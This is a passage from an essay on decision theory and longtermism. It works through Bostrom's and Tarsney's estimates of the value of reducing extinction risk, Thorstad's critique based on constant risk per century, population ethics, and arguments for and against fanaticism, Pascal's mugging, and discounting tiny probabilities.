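Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives such technology could support. He counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. At 10 billion people per star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. It could support far more simulated minds. Computers built around each star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so the whole supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated lives every century.

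Even on the lower estimate, reaching the stars one second sooner would add more than 10 trillion lives, which seems to be a very strong reason to want faster growth. Bostrom still concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people could only bring settlement forward by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth as much as starting it 10 million years earlier. So in his view, the most important thing about a fast-growth scenario is how it affects humanity's chance of survival.

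Small changes in that chance are worth a great deal even if nobody leaves the planet. In a 2013 paper that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He then considers reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), which would save 100 million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

### Tarsney's two models

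In his multiplication, Bostrom assumes that humanity, once saved, will have the whole of that future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), allows for later events that cancel the benefit. (Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.) He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is work to prevent human extinction, such as research on engineered diseases.

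To estimate what the research would achieve, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion. He thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low and chooses it to make the test hard for longtermists.

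Surviving the thousand years then matters only until a later event makes it irrelevant. A war might destroy humanity anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. If they happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that none has happened by year *t* is *e*^(−*rt*).

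In the simpler of his two models, people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life every year, for up to 500 million years. That is 600,000 times the benefit of the health programmes each year. Unless *r* is extremely low, the research is worth roughly

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 / *r* = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ / *r*

times as much as the health programmes. It comes out ahead only if *r* is below about 1.2 in 100 million, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. Even at *r* = 0, it is worth only six times as much.

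In the other model, people start settling other stars in a thousand years, moving outwards in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The settled region is a sphere, so its volume grows with the cube of time. Each star supports 300 million people. Adding up *t*³ × *e*^(−*rt*) over all future years gives 6/*r*⁴, so while settlement remains within the Milky Way, dividing *r* by ten makes the research about 10,000 times more valuable. The research is now the better option if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3 percent a century.

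The next table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

| Cancelling events per year (*r*) | People stay on Earth | People spread through space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Suppose someone gives expansion into space only a 1 in 1,000 chance and takes *r* to be 1 in 10,000. Expansion then contributes 0.0033 to the expected value of the research, and staying on Earth contributes 0.00012, so the unlikely scenario accounts for more than 96 percent of the total. But the total is still far below 1, so the health programmes remain the better use of the money.

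That changes if *r* is uncertain too. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of expansion below 1 in 1,000, or to put the chance that *r* is one in a million or lower, if expansion happens, below 1 in 1,000. Together these give a probability of one in a million, and multiplying that by 47 million makes the research 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. Nearly all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million case. He also considers a future in which each star powers computers running 10²⁵ happy minds. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of that, given expansion, raises the multiple to about 160 billion.

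Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if we simply maximize expected value, but that it may owe its success to minuscule probabilities. He suggests measuring this dependence by asking how much probability we would have to ignore, among the best and worst outcomes combined, before the ranking of the options changed. On pessimistic assumptions, the advantage of the research might depend on a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. For someone who thinks that $1 million has a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference, and that each of the optimistic assumptions is more likely than not, the figure might be 10⁻⁸ or more. The question about fanaticism is whether anyone should act on such probabilities. Their size is also a matter of judgment. One reviewer suggested that the most optimistic assumptions about computers and travel speeds might deserve a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰,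 which Tarsney considers overconfident.

### If every century is dangerous

Many people who want to reduce the risk of extinction also think that risk is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that such pessimism weakens the case for reducing the risk, unless the danger will soon pass.

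Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century (here *r* is a risk per century, not per year). The expected number of further centuries is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

which is about 1/*r* when *r* is small. At a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity can expect four more centuries. At 1 percent, it can expect 99.

If someone removes all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, humanity is sure to survive this century and then faces the same odds as before. The expected number of centuries rises by exactly one in both cases, from 4 to 5 in the first and from 99 to 100 in the second. Removing a tenth of this century's risk therefore adds a tenth of a century.

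Bostrom's figures shrink dramatically on this assumption. With a billion people alive in each century and a constant 20 percent risk, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves

10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ / 0.2 = 50

lives in expectation, compared with his 100 million. By the same reasoning, a percentage point of safety is worth about five years of additional future, compared with his 10 million.

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ must be a change in cumulative risk, the risk of dying out at any time in the next ten million centuries, which is much harder to achieve than it sounds. If the risk per century were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. That is around 100,000 times lower than estimates like Ord's.

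Removing one danger is also worth less when others remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its level. If that risk is 2 percent a century and a million years of human life are at stake, each year of life saved costs about 12 cents. Thorstad recalculates with a total risk of 20 percent a century and assumes that the spending helps only in this century. The cost rises to $250, against about $100 for the best global health programmes.

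A growing population makes up for some of this. In Thorstad's version, where the value of each century grows with the cube of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 75 million times if it is 0.2 percent. But growth in that version begins at once, whereas Tarsney's settlers leave only after a thousand years and their early colonies add little. If a risk of 20 percent a century continued after they left, the research in Tarsney's model would be worth about a fifty-thousandth as much as the health programmes.

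Thorstad also doubts that settlement would be so fast, because migrants usually leave when a place becomes crowded, not as soon as they arrive. If each new colony took a thousand years to fill up before sending people to the next star, about five light-years away, settlement would advance at 0.5 percent of the speed of light. The break-even rate in Tarsney's model would then fall from 0.000135 a year to 0.0000145. I estimate that his multiple of 47 would drop to about 0.04, which reverses the choice. A 1 in 10 chance that his original speed is right would raise it to about 5.

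### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has acquired dangerous technology but hasn't yet learned to control it. Thorstad agrees that if risk falls after such a period, reducing today's risk could be enormously valuable. The table assumes a risk of 20 percent a century during that period and gives the value, in centuries of human existence, of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

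| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The perils have to be short as well as temporary. If they last 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before they end, whatever people do today.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a quick fall in risk and finds none of them strong enough. The first is that humanity may become wiser, for example by learning to act together. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so a world government would protect at most twenty times as many people as each of them does, and he thinks this difference is too small to explain the fall in risk required. The second is that richer societies spend more on safety. He replies that the worst dangers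 come from technology rather than consumption, and that each country would prefer to let others pay for protection. The third is that humanity may settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that AI could end the perils by putting a single authority in charge of managing them.

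Growth matters here because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, it could get humanity through the time of perils sooner. Suppose that period lasts two centuries if growth is fast and ten centuries if growth is ordinary, and that the risk afterwards is 0.1 percent per century. A fast-growth scenario with a probability of 5 percent would then account for 23 percent of the expected value of reducing today's risk. This assumes that fast growth doesn't raise the risk per century by concentrating the same dangers in less time.

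*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that giving long survival a very low probability is overconfident, and that even a constant risk might be much lower than 0.1 percent a year. A lower constant risk raises the value of a fixed reduction, such as a thousandth of a percentage point, but the value of removing all of this century's risk remains one century at any *r*.

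Doubt about whether the risk will fall is more helpful to longtermists. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that risk will stay at 20 percent a century forever, but gives a 1 percent chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 percent a century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the first scenario and 160 in the second. The expected value is about 1.7 centuries, and 94 percent of it comes from the scenario they consider unlikely. Thorstad's arithmetic therefore still allows a small probability to dominate the calculation, but longtermists need a credible probability for lasting safety as well as for a large population.

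### Which moral views count the extra lives

All of these calculations rely on the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives. On this view, creating a happy person is as good as adding the same amount of welfare to people who already exist. Many philosophers reject the view because it implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Bostrom notes that his argument still works if extra lives count for somewhat less as the population grows, as long as a significant part of their value adds up.

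A person-affecting view considers how well things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway, and doesn't count failing to create happy people as a loss. In Bostrom's illustration, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total, so lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ would save 2,400 years of life. On the total view, the same reduction would save 10 billion years of life in his billion-year example, but only 5,000 if the risk stays at 20 percent a century. The choice between the two views therefore matters far more if humanity will one day be safe than if it won't.

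People alive today might also live to see the boom. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to assign less than a 1 percent chance to medical or technological advances making this possible. If much longer lives and greater mental powers kept adding to people's welfare, even a person-affecting view could put astronomical value on that small chance. Speed would then matter as well as safety, because people would die of old age during any delay. A person-affecting view can therefore support faster growth more strongly than the total view, on which Bostrom thinks safety should always take priority over speed.

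Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare, so a fast-growth scenario gets no extra weight for having more people at the same level of welfare. Higher incomes do raise the average, but declining marginal utility again limits the gain. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, even infinite income would raise average welfare only from 6 to 7.

Critical-level views add up welfare across lives but subtract a fixed amount from each, so a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds that amount. With a threshold of 6.5 on the same scale, a year of life at today's income would count as −0.5, and a year at 237 times today's income as about +0.5. Extra people would make an ordinary future worse and a rich one better, and both effects would grow with the population. On such a view, a fast-growth scenario could get much extra weight, but only if it brought high incomes as well as more lives.

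Someone unsure which view is right might average over them, just as they average over forecasts. In Bostrom's billion-year example, a 1 percent credence in the total view would contribute 100 million expected years of life, compared with about 2,400 from a 99 percent credence in the person-affecting view. Tarsney points out that the total view tends to dominate its rivals in such averages. The calculation assumes that a year of life has the same value on both views, and philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

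## Is it rational to let tiny probabilities decide?

If extra lives add value without limit, a one-in-a-million chance of settling the galaxy can outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation. Some philosophers accept this, while others conclude that the method is flawed. The thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging takes the same reasoning to an extreme.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published the story in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to kill simulated people, in a number far too large to write out in digits. He is almost certainly lying, but with so many lives at stake, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to make paying the better choice.

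In 2009 Nick Bostrom retold the story with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will return the next day and use magic to extend Pascal's life. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more to Pascal than the wallet, so he hands it over.

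The mugger wins because he can answer any doubt by raising his offer. This works only if Pascal's doubts grow more slowly than the offer. If doubling the promised days always made the promise less than half as believable, no offer would be large enough.

### What fanaticism means

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) states the general principle behind the story, known as fanaticism. For any probability *p* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance *p* of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same principle recklessness.

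The definition doesn't specify how large *V* must be. A fanatic could turn down a one-in-a-trillion chance of a million happy years and take one happy year for certain, as long as they would accept the same odds of some longer happy life.

Acting on a small probability isn't fanatical in itself. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes Kayla, who has a slight cough, probably from allergies. She misses her mother's birthday party because she might have Covid-19 and her grandfather will be there. She gives up something important and will probably gain nothing, but her choice seems reasonable. Fanaticism extends this kind of trade to every probability, however small.

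Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. For any probability *p*, however small, there is then an outcome more than 1/*p* times as good as a sure thing, so its value multiplied by *p* is greater than the value of the sure thing. At a probability of one in a billion, any outcome more than a billion times as good is enough.

Higher incomes are unlikely to add enough value for a tiny probability of them to decide a choice, because marginal utility declines. Even at γ = 1, where utility has no ceiling, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a boom, with no growth otherwise, would match 30 years of certain 2 percent growth only if the boom raised incomes to about 10²⁵⁸ times today's level. Extra lives could add enough value on the total view, so fanaticism matters much more for arguments about how many people will live than about how rich they will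 be.

### The devil's bargain

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism is hard to avoid, even for people who find it absurd. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9 percent chance of giving you ten years. Each time you accept, he offers another swap that multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

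| Trades | Happy years on the ticket | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 percent |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37 percent |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade raises the expected number of years almost tenfold, so each looks worth making. But someone who makes all 50,000 has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Someone who stops earlier refuses a life ten times as long because its probability is 0.1 percent lower.

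The example leads to a choice between three claims:

1. **Recklessness:** For any sure payoff and any positive probability, there is some finite payoff that is better to have at that probability.
2. **Timidity:** However strictly we define a slight fall in probability, there is some such fall that no increase in the payoff can make up for.
3. **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

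At least one of them must be true. If timidity is false, we can start with any certain payoff and make up for a slight fall in its probability by increasing the payoff enough. We can repeat this until the probability is as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff, which is what recklessness claims.

A person can keep the probability high by accepting only smaller and smaller cuts, but is then timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition. Cuts of 0.1 percentage points, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on never add up to more than 0.2 points, so the probability would never fall below 99.8 percent. A commenter in the forum thread *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* objects on similar grounds to Wilkinson's version of the argument, which assumes that the same proportional cut is acceptable at every step.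 Someone who will never go below 99.8 percent is timid because, at some point just above it, they must refuse a tiny cut whatever the payoff.

They also give an argument against timidity that doesn't use the devil's trades. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of paying out, and a payout saves 1,000 lives. The first change makes 99 percent of payouts save 10,000 lives and the other 1 percent save 999. This seems much better, since the worst payout saves only one life fewer. The second change raises the usual payout to 100,000 lives and lowers the bad one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the usual payout saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and the bad one saves nobody, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 to 9.9 percent. Someone who accepts every change has accepted a slightly lower probability in exchange for a larger payoff, which a timid person must sometimes refuse to do.

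Few people want to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give it up either, but they think it would be fair to become more confident in non-transitivity after reading their paper, because they raise new problems for the other two options and none for this one.

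### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson, who thinks we should accept fanaticism, illustrates it with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 gift to the first will pay for bednets that prevent one death from malaria. The second studies whether computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, could support conscious minds in the distant future. This research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson accepts that most people would choose the bednets, but argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger consequences.

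One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a principle called scale independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it should still be at least as good when all the payoffs in both are multiplied by the same number. The principle applies to value itself. If a 50 percent chance of saving three lives is better than saving one for certain, then a 50 percent chance of saving 3,000 should be better than saving 1,000 for certain. People don't follow this rule with money, because extra money matters less to a rich person. Someone might prefer a coin toss for $3 to a sure $1, yet prefer a sure $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million.

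A probability can be lowered from 100 percent to one in a billion in extremely small steps. If some increase in the payoff made up for the lower probability at every step, scale independence would let us use the same multiple for payoffs of any size. Multiplying these increases together would then give a payoff large enough that, by transitivity, the one-in-a-billion chance would be better than the sure thing. The same argument works for any tiny probability, so anyone who accepts scale independence and transitivity but rejects fanaticism must hold that at some step no multiple is enough. They would have to deny that a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is better than a very slightly higher chance of saving one.

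We can avoid letting tiny probabilities decide by rejecting scale independence, the principle that multiplying the value of every outcome by the same positive number doesn't change how our options rank. One way to reject it is to put an upper limit on utility. Wilkinson objects that the ranking of our options could then depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Suppose the utility of a world with *n* happy lives, including past ones, is *n*/(*n* + 1,000), which never reaches 1. We can either add 100 happy lives for certain or take a 15 percent chance of adding 1,000. If there are no other happy lives, the certain option has higher expected utility. If there are 10,000 others, the gamble does, so the number of happy lives in ancient Egypt could change which option ranks higher.

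| Happy lives in the past | Utility gained by the sure option | Expected utility gained by the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.075 | Sure option |
| 9,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | Gamble |

The right choice has changed because of people who died thousands of years ago, whom we cannot affect. Some limited utility functions avoid this result, but Wilkinson has another argument that addresses those.

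Wilkinson's argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, which historians know less about than Egypt. It relies on stochastic dominance, the principle by which an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some of them. Suppose you reject fanaticism, so you don't consider some long shot better than a safe option. If you add enough uncertainty about the value of what happened in the Indus Valley to both options, the long shot can dominate. Roughly, when the total is already very uncertain, the chance of reaching any given level depends mostly on how much expected value an option adds, rather than on whether the gain is small and certain or large and unlikely. You should therefore choose the long shot. But if fixed facts about the past don't affect your ranking, you also know that you would no longer consider the long shot better after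 studying the Indus Valley, whatever you learned. Wilkinson considers this even more absurd than fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas make a related argument about distant galaxies. Suppose there is a probability *p* that *n* happy people exist in a galaxy we can't affect. We can choose option B, which creates *n* happy people here with probability *q*, or option C, which creates *N* happy people here with probability *p*, where *p* is more than a trillion times *q* and *N* is a trillion times *n*. Option C seems obviously better. But suppose C succeeds exactly when the distant people exist, and B succeeds only when they don't.

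| Happy people | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| In total with B | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| In total with C | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

In total, C gives a slightly lower probability of a much larger number of people. In some case like this, a timid person must deny that C is better. The reason would be the people in the other galaxy, whose existence doesn't depend on the choice.

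### Gambles that are better than all their prizes

The main case against fanaticism comes from the St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle. Flip a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first flip, the prize is 2 units of utility, on the second it is 4, on the third 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

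The gamble's expected utility is infinite, so anyone who maximizes expected utility should prefer the gamble to any fixed prize, including every prize it could pay. Such a person, holding tickets for two independent gambles of this kind, would rather swap the first ticket's winnings, however large, for the second ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good at the start.

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness causes the same trouble even if we assume nothing about expected utility. Recklessness implies that for any payoff, there is a second such that a ½ chance of it is better than getting the first for certain. There is then a third such that a ¼ chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances together is better than any single payoff on the list.

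This forces a reckless person to reject one of two very plausible principles:

- If A will turn out at least as well as B whatever happens, A is at least as good as B.
- If A is better than every possible result of B, A is better than B.

The first principle implies that the new gamble is better than each of its results. The second then implies that the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible.

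Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, a short book from Cambridge University Press, turns this into a trap using the St Petersburg prizes. You choose between two tickets that depend on flips of the same blue coin. The worse ticket pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, while the better one pays twice as much for every possible result. But if you choose the better ticket, you will see what it has won and can then swap the winnings for a new gamble on a green coin, which pays only 2, 4, 8 and so on.

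A fanatic will always swap, because the green gamble is better than any fixed amount. Knowing this, the fanatic should treat the good ticket as if it were the green gamble and choose the cheap ticket, ending up with half of what the good ticket would have paid. Tarsney thinks the fanatic's best reply is that even a rational person can't avoid every such loss when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes.

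Fanaticism about finite prizes also leads back to Pascal's original wager. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than any given certain lifespan, the same chance of living forever must be at least as good as the chance of that long life. So a reckless person who thinks an infinite payoff is possible must prefer any chance of it to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is almost sure infinite payoffs are impossible. Its people could create a utopia, but if they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on researching how to achieve an infinite payoff. Decades of failure would not change their minds unless they became completely certain that it was impossible.

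Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that our intuitions about recklessness might be unreliable. People find very large payoffs hard to imagine, and in real life they would rightly suspect a trick. But this doesn't resolve the conflict between recklessness and the two principles.

### Why the same principles support both sides

The argument about distant galaxies relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options doesn't change which is better. Russell shows that this principle is false if stochastic dominance is true and only the number of happy lives matters.

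Let W be the St Petersburg gamble with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, counted in happy lives. Two slightly worse gambles, X and Y, have the same odds but prizes of 1, 3, 7 and so on. By separability, W here plus W in a distant galaxy should be better than X here plus Y there.

Russell then links the gambles with one extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives one less than twice W's result. If it lands tails, the payoffs are swapped. Each gamble keeps its original odds, but the totals are now as follows.

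| W's result | W here plus W there | X plus Y if the extra coin lands heads | X plus Y if it lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 + 15 = 16 | 15 + 1 = 16 |

The two combinations give the same number of lives in every case, so neither can be better. Anyone who keeps stochastic dominance must either give up separability or accept that something other than the total number of happy lives matters.

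Russell finds a similar problem in Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument. It assumes that one option isn't better than another now if, whatever we might learn, it still wouldn't be better. A fanatic can't accept this. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg-style gambles, one with slightly higher prizes. That gamble is better by stochastic dominance, yet whatever it turns out to pay, the fanatic would rather have the other one. The assumption and stochastic dominance together therefore rule out fanaticism. Wilkinson's argument uses both to support fanaticism, so its premises can't all be true.

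In both cases, a narrower principle avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, given some stronger assumptions elsewhere. Separability, for example, might apply only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. That would cover most practical decisions about growth, but a defender would need to explain why distant events matter for infinite gambles but not for finite ones. Russell leaves open whether anyone can explain this, and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

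These results weaken the case for fanaticism but don't establish the opposite view. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, goes further and argues there is little reason to give up the common-sense view. He thinks some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, and others raise problems that fanatics face too.

### The permissive view

Tarsney takes a middle position. He thinks a range of attitudes to tiny probabilities are rational, but the most extreme ones are not.

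The argument for fanaticism that he finds most compelling is based on each possible person's chance of existing. Suppose a billion possible groups each contain 1,000 people who would have happy lives. One option creates exactly one group, chosen at random, so 1,000 people will certainly exist. The other has a one-in-a-billion chance of creating all the groups and otherwise creates nobody. Every possible person has a one-in-a-billion chance of existing under either option. If only these chances matter, the options are equally good, and adding more people to the second would make it better. The same reasoning works for any probability, so it leads to fanaticism.

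Tarsney rejects the idea that only individual chances matter. He imagines that a black hole will destroy the Earth and humanity can build only one of two spaceships. The first will work only if the universe is full of other civilisations, and the second only if it is otherwise nearly empty. Both possibilities are equally likely, and everyone has the same chances with either ship. He thinks it is reasonable to prefer the second ship because it makes intelligent life much more likely to exist somewhere. If he is right, we can reasonably care about reaching a good enough outcome overall, which is also the concern that makes fanaticism seem wrong.

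But the opposite view can't be right in its most general form either. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that it conflicts with very weak principles of rational choice. Suppose someone would always rather save one extra life for certain than prevent a one-in-a-million chance of any disaster, however large. They are offered a series of trades on a draw with a million equally likely tickets. The first trade saves one extra life whichever ticket is drawn, but loses a million lives if it is ticket 1. The second does the same with ticket 2, and so on. This person should regard every trade as an improvement. Yet after all million trades, each ticket has gained a million lives and lost a million, so nothing has changed.

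A narrower rule against acting on improbable outcomes would not cover many real decisions. For example, an action that lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9999 percent has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it, but the rule would not apply because the catastrophe itself isn't improbable.

According to Tarsney, a rational person may put a limit on utility, or may have no settled preference between some long shots and safe options. The limit can be high enough that the person acts like a fanatic across any ordinary range of choices. On this view, unlimited fanaticism is irrational because it leads to traps like the one with the coins, and unlimited resistance to small changes in probability is irrational because it leads to circular preferences. This position seems to fit the arguments better than either extreme, but it has drawbacks. It gives up the idea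 that only individual chances matter, and it offers less guidance, since two rational people can disagree about the same gamble even if they agree about every probability and value.

Tarsney thinks the disagreement will often disappear in practice, for the same reason that uncertainty about the Indus Valley favoured the long shot. We are very unsure how much good and bad there has been in the rest of the world. If total value is the sum of the value of individual lives, he estimates that this uncertainty amounts to at least billions of human lives. On some further assumptions, a chance of an enormous benefit then dominates a sure benefit if its probability is greater than roughly

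*sure benefit* / *spread of the background uncertainty*

Suppose the spread, meaning the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is a billion lives. A long shot would then beat saving one life for certain if its probability were above about one in a billion, and would beat saving 1,000 lives for certain if its probability were above about one in a million. Below those thresholds, Tarsney's view lets people refuse the long shot however large the prize. The result depends on adding up value across the whole universe, so people who reject that view of value have no reason to accept the thresholds.

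Uncertainty about ethics may also push people towards fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who isn't sure which theory of value is right and combines the theories using expected utility. If even one of the theories is reckless, the combination has no upper limit, so this person must be reckless too. They note that acting on whichever theory seems most likely to be true would avoid this, but would mean ignoring all the others.

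### Where growth arguments fall

Preparing for a 5 or 10 percent chance of fast growth doesn't require fanaticism, provided the preparations will reliably help if growth does speed up. Even a timid person could prepare, since timidity means only that no improvement in the outcome can justify some cuts in probability, and those cuts may occur at probabilities far below 5 percent.

The chance of making a difference is much smaller when one person's action is unlikely to change anything even if fast growth comes. Thornley (2026) accepts that work on AI safety could resemble Pascal's mugging for this reason, even if disaster were likely. He thinks it doesn't, because AI development is concentrated in a few places and some individuals have a real chance of influencing the people in charge. A donor may have far less influence. If fast growth has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a donation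 would then have a 1 in 100 million chance of improving the outcome, the donation's overall chance of making a difference is one in a billion.

Whether acting on a one-in-a-billion chance is fanatical depends partly on who is deciding. Suppose 100 million people could each pay $10 towards a programme with a 10 percent chance of preventing $100 billion of damage. Together they would pay $1 billion for an expected benefit of $10 billion, and few people would call that a Pascalian gamble. But if each payment contributes equally, each person has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the damage. If they all ignore chances that small, nobody pays, and they miss a bet they would gladly have taken as a group. A government deciding for all of them can act on the 10 percent. A lone donor facing the same one-in-a-billion chance can't count on the others to pay, and would need to be willing to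 act on very long odds or have some reason to think the chance is higher.

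## Can small probabilities be ignored, or large values capped?

A donor who has only a one-in-a-billion chance of improving a fast-growth future could ignore chances that small, and some philosophers defend doing so on principle. Others limit how much any outcome can be worth, or favour decision rules that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. These methods affect high-growth scenarios very differently, and some increase the weight such scenarios get.

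### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very small probabilities "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The philosopher Bradley Monton, who translated the line, calls this idea Nicolausian discounting. Its main recent defenders are Monton and Nicholas Smith, who describes such probabilities as rationally negligible. In the simplest version, one chooses a probability threshold, treats every outcome less likely than that as impossible, and maximizes expected utility over the rest. Tarsney notes that regulators have a similar idea, called de minimis risk, but mostly treat it as a rule of thumb.

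Ignoring probabilities below a threshold blocks the mugger's argument, but its effect on fast growth depends on the threshold. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the chance of growth above 10 percent a year in the late 2040s appeared to be about 0.9 percent for economists and 1.4 percent for AI experts. With a threshold of 1 percent, the economists would ignore fast growth and the AI experts would give it full weight, although their estimates are close. With a threshold of one in 100,000, both groups would give it full weight.

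Any particular threshold for ignoring small probabilities is hard to defend. Beckstead and Thomas consider a threshold of 0.00001. If value has no limit, then for any sure thing, a 0.000011 chance of some prize would still be better, and that bet seems almost as objectionable as one just below the threshold. They suggest that a vague threshold might make this less awkward.

A more serious problem is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose we ignore outcomes with a probability below 1 in 1,000, and fast growth has a 5 percent probability. Fast growth is above the threshold if we treat it as one outcome, but if we divide it into 100 equally likely growth rates, each has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and falls below the threshold. We could divide ordinary growth in the same way.

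| Description of the future | Each ordinary outcome | Each fast outcome | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary outcome, one fast | 95 percent | 5 percent | Both |
| One ordinary outcome, 100 fast | 95 percent | 0.05 percent | Ordinary growth only |
| 1,000 ordinary outcomes, 100 fast | 0.095 percent | 0.05 percent | Nothing |

The economy is the same in every row. If growth can take any value in a continuous range, each exact value has zero probability, so the rule eliminates all of them at any threshold.

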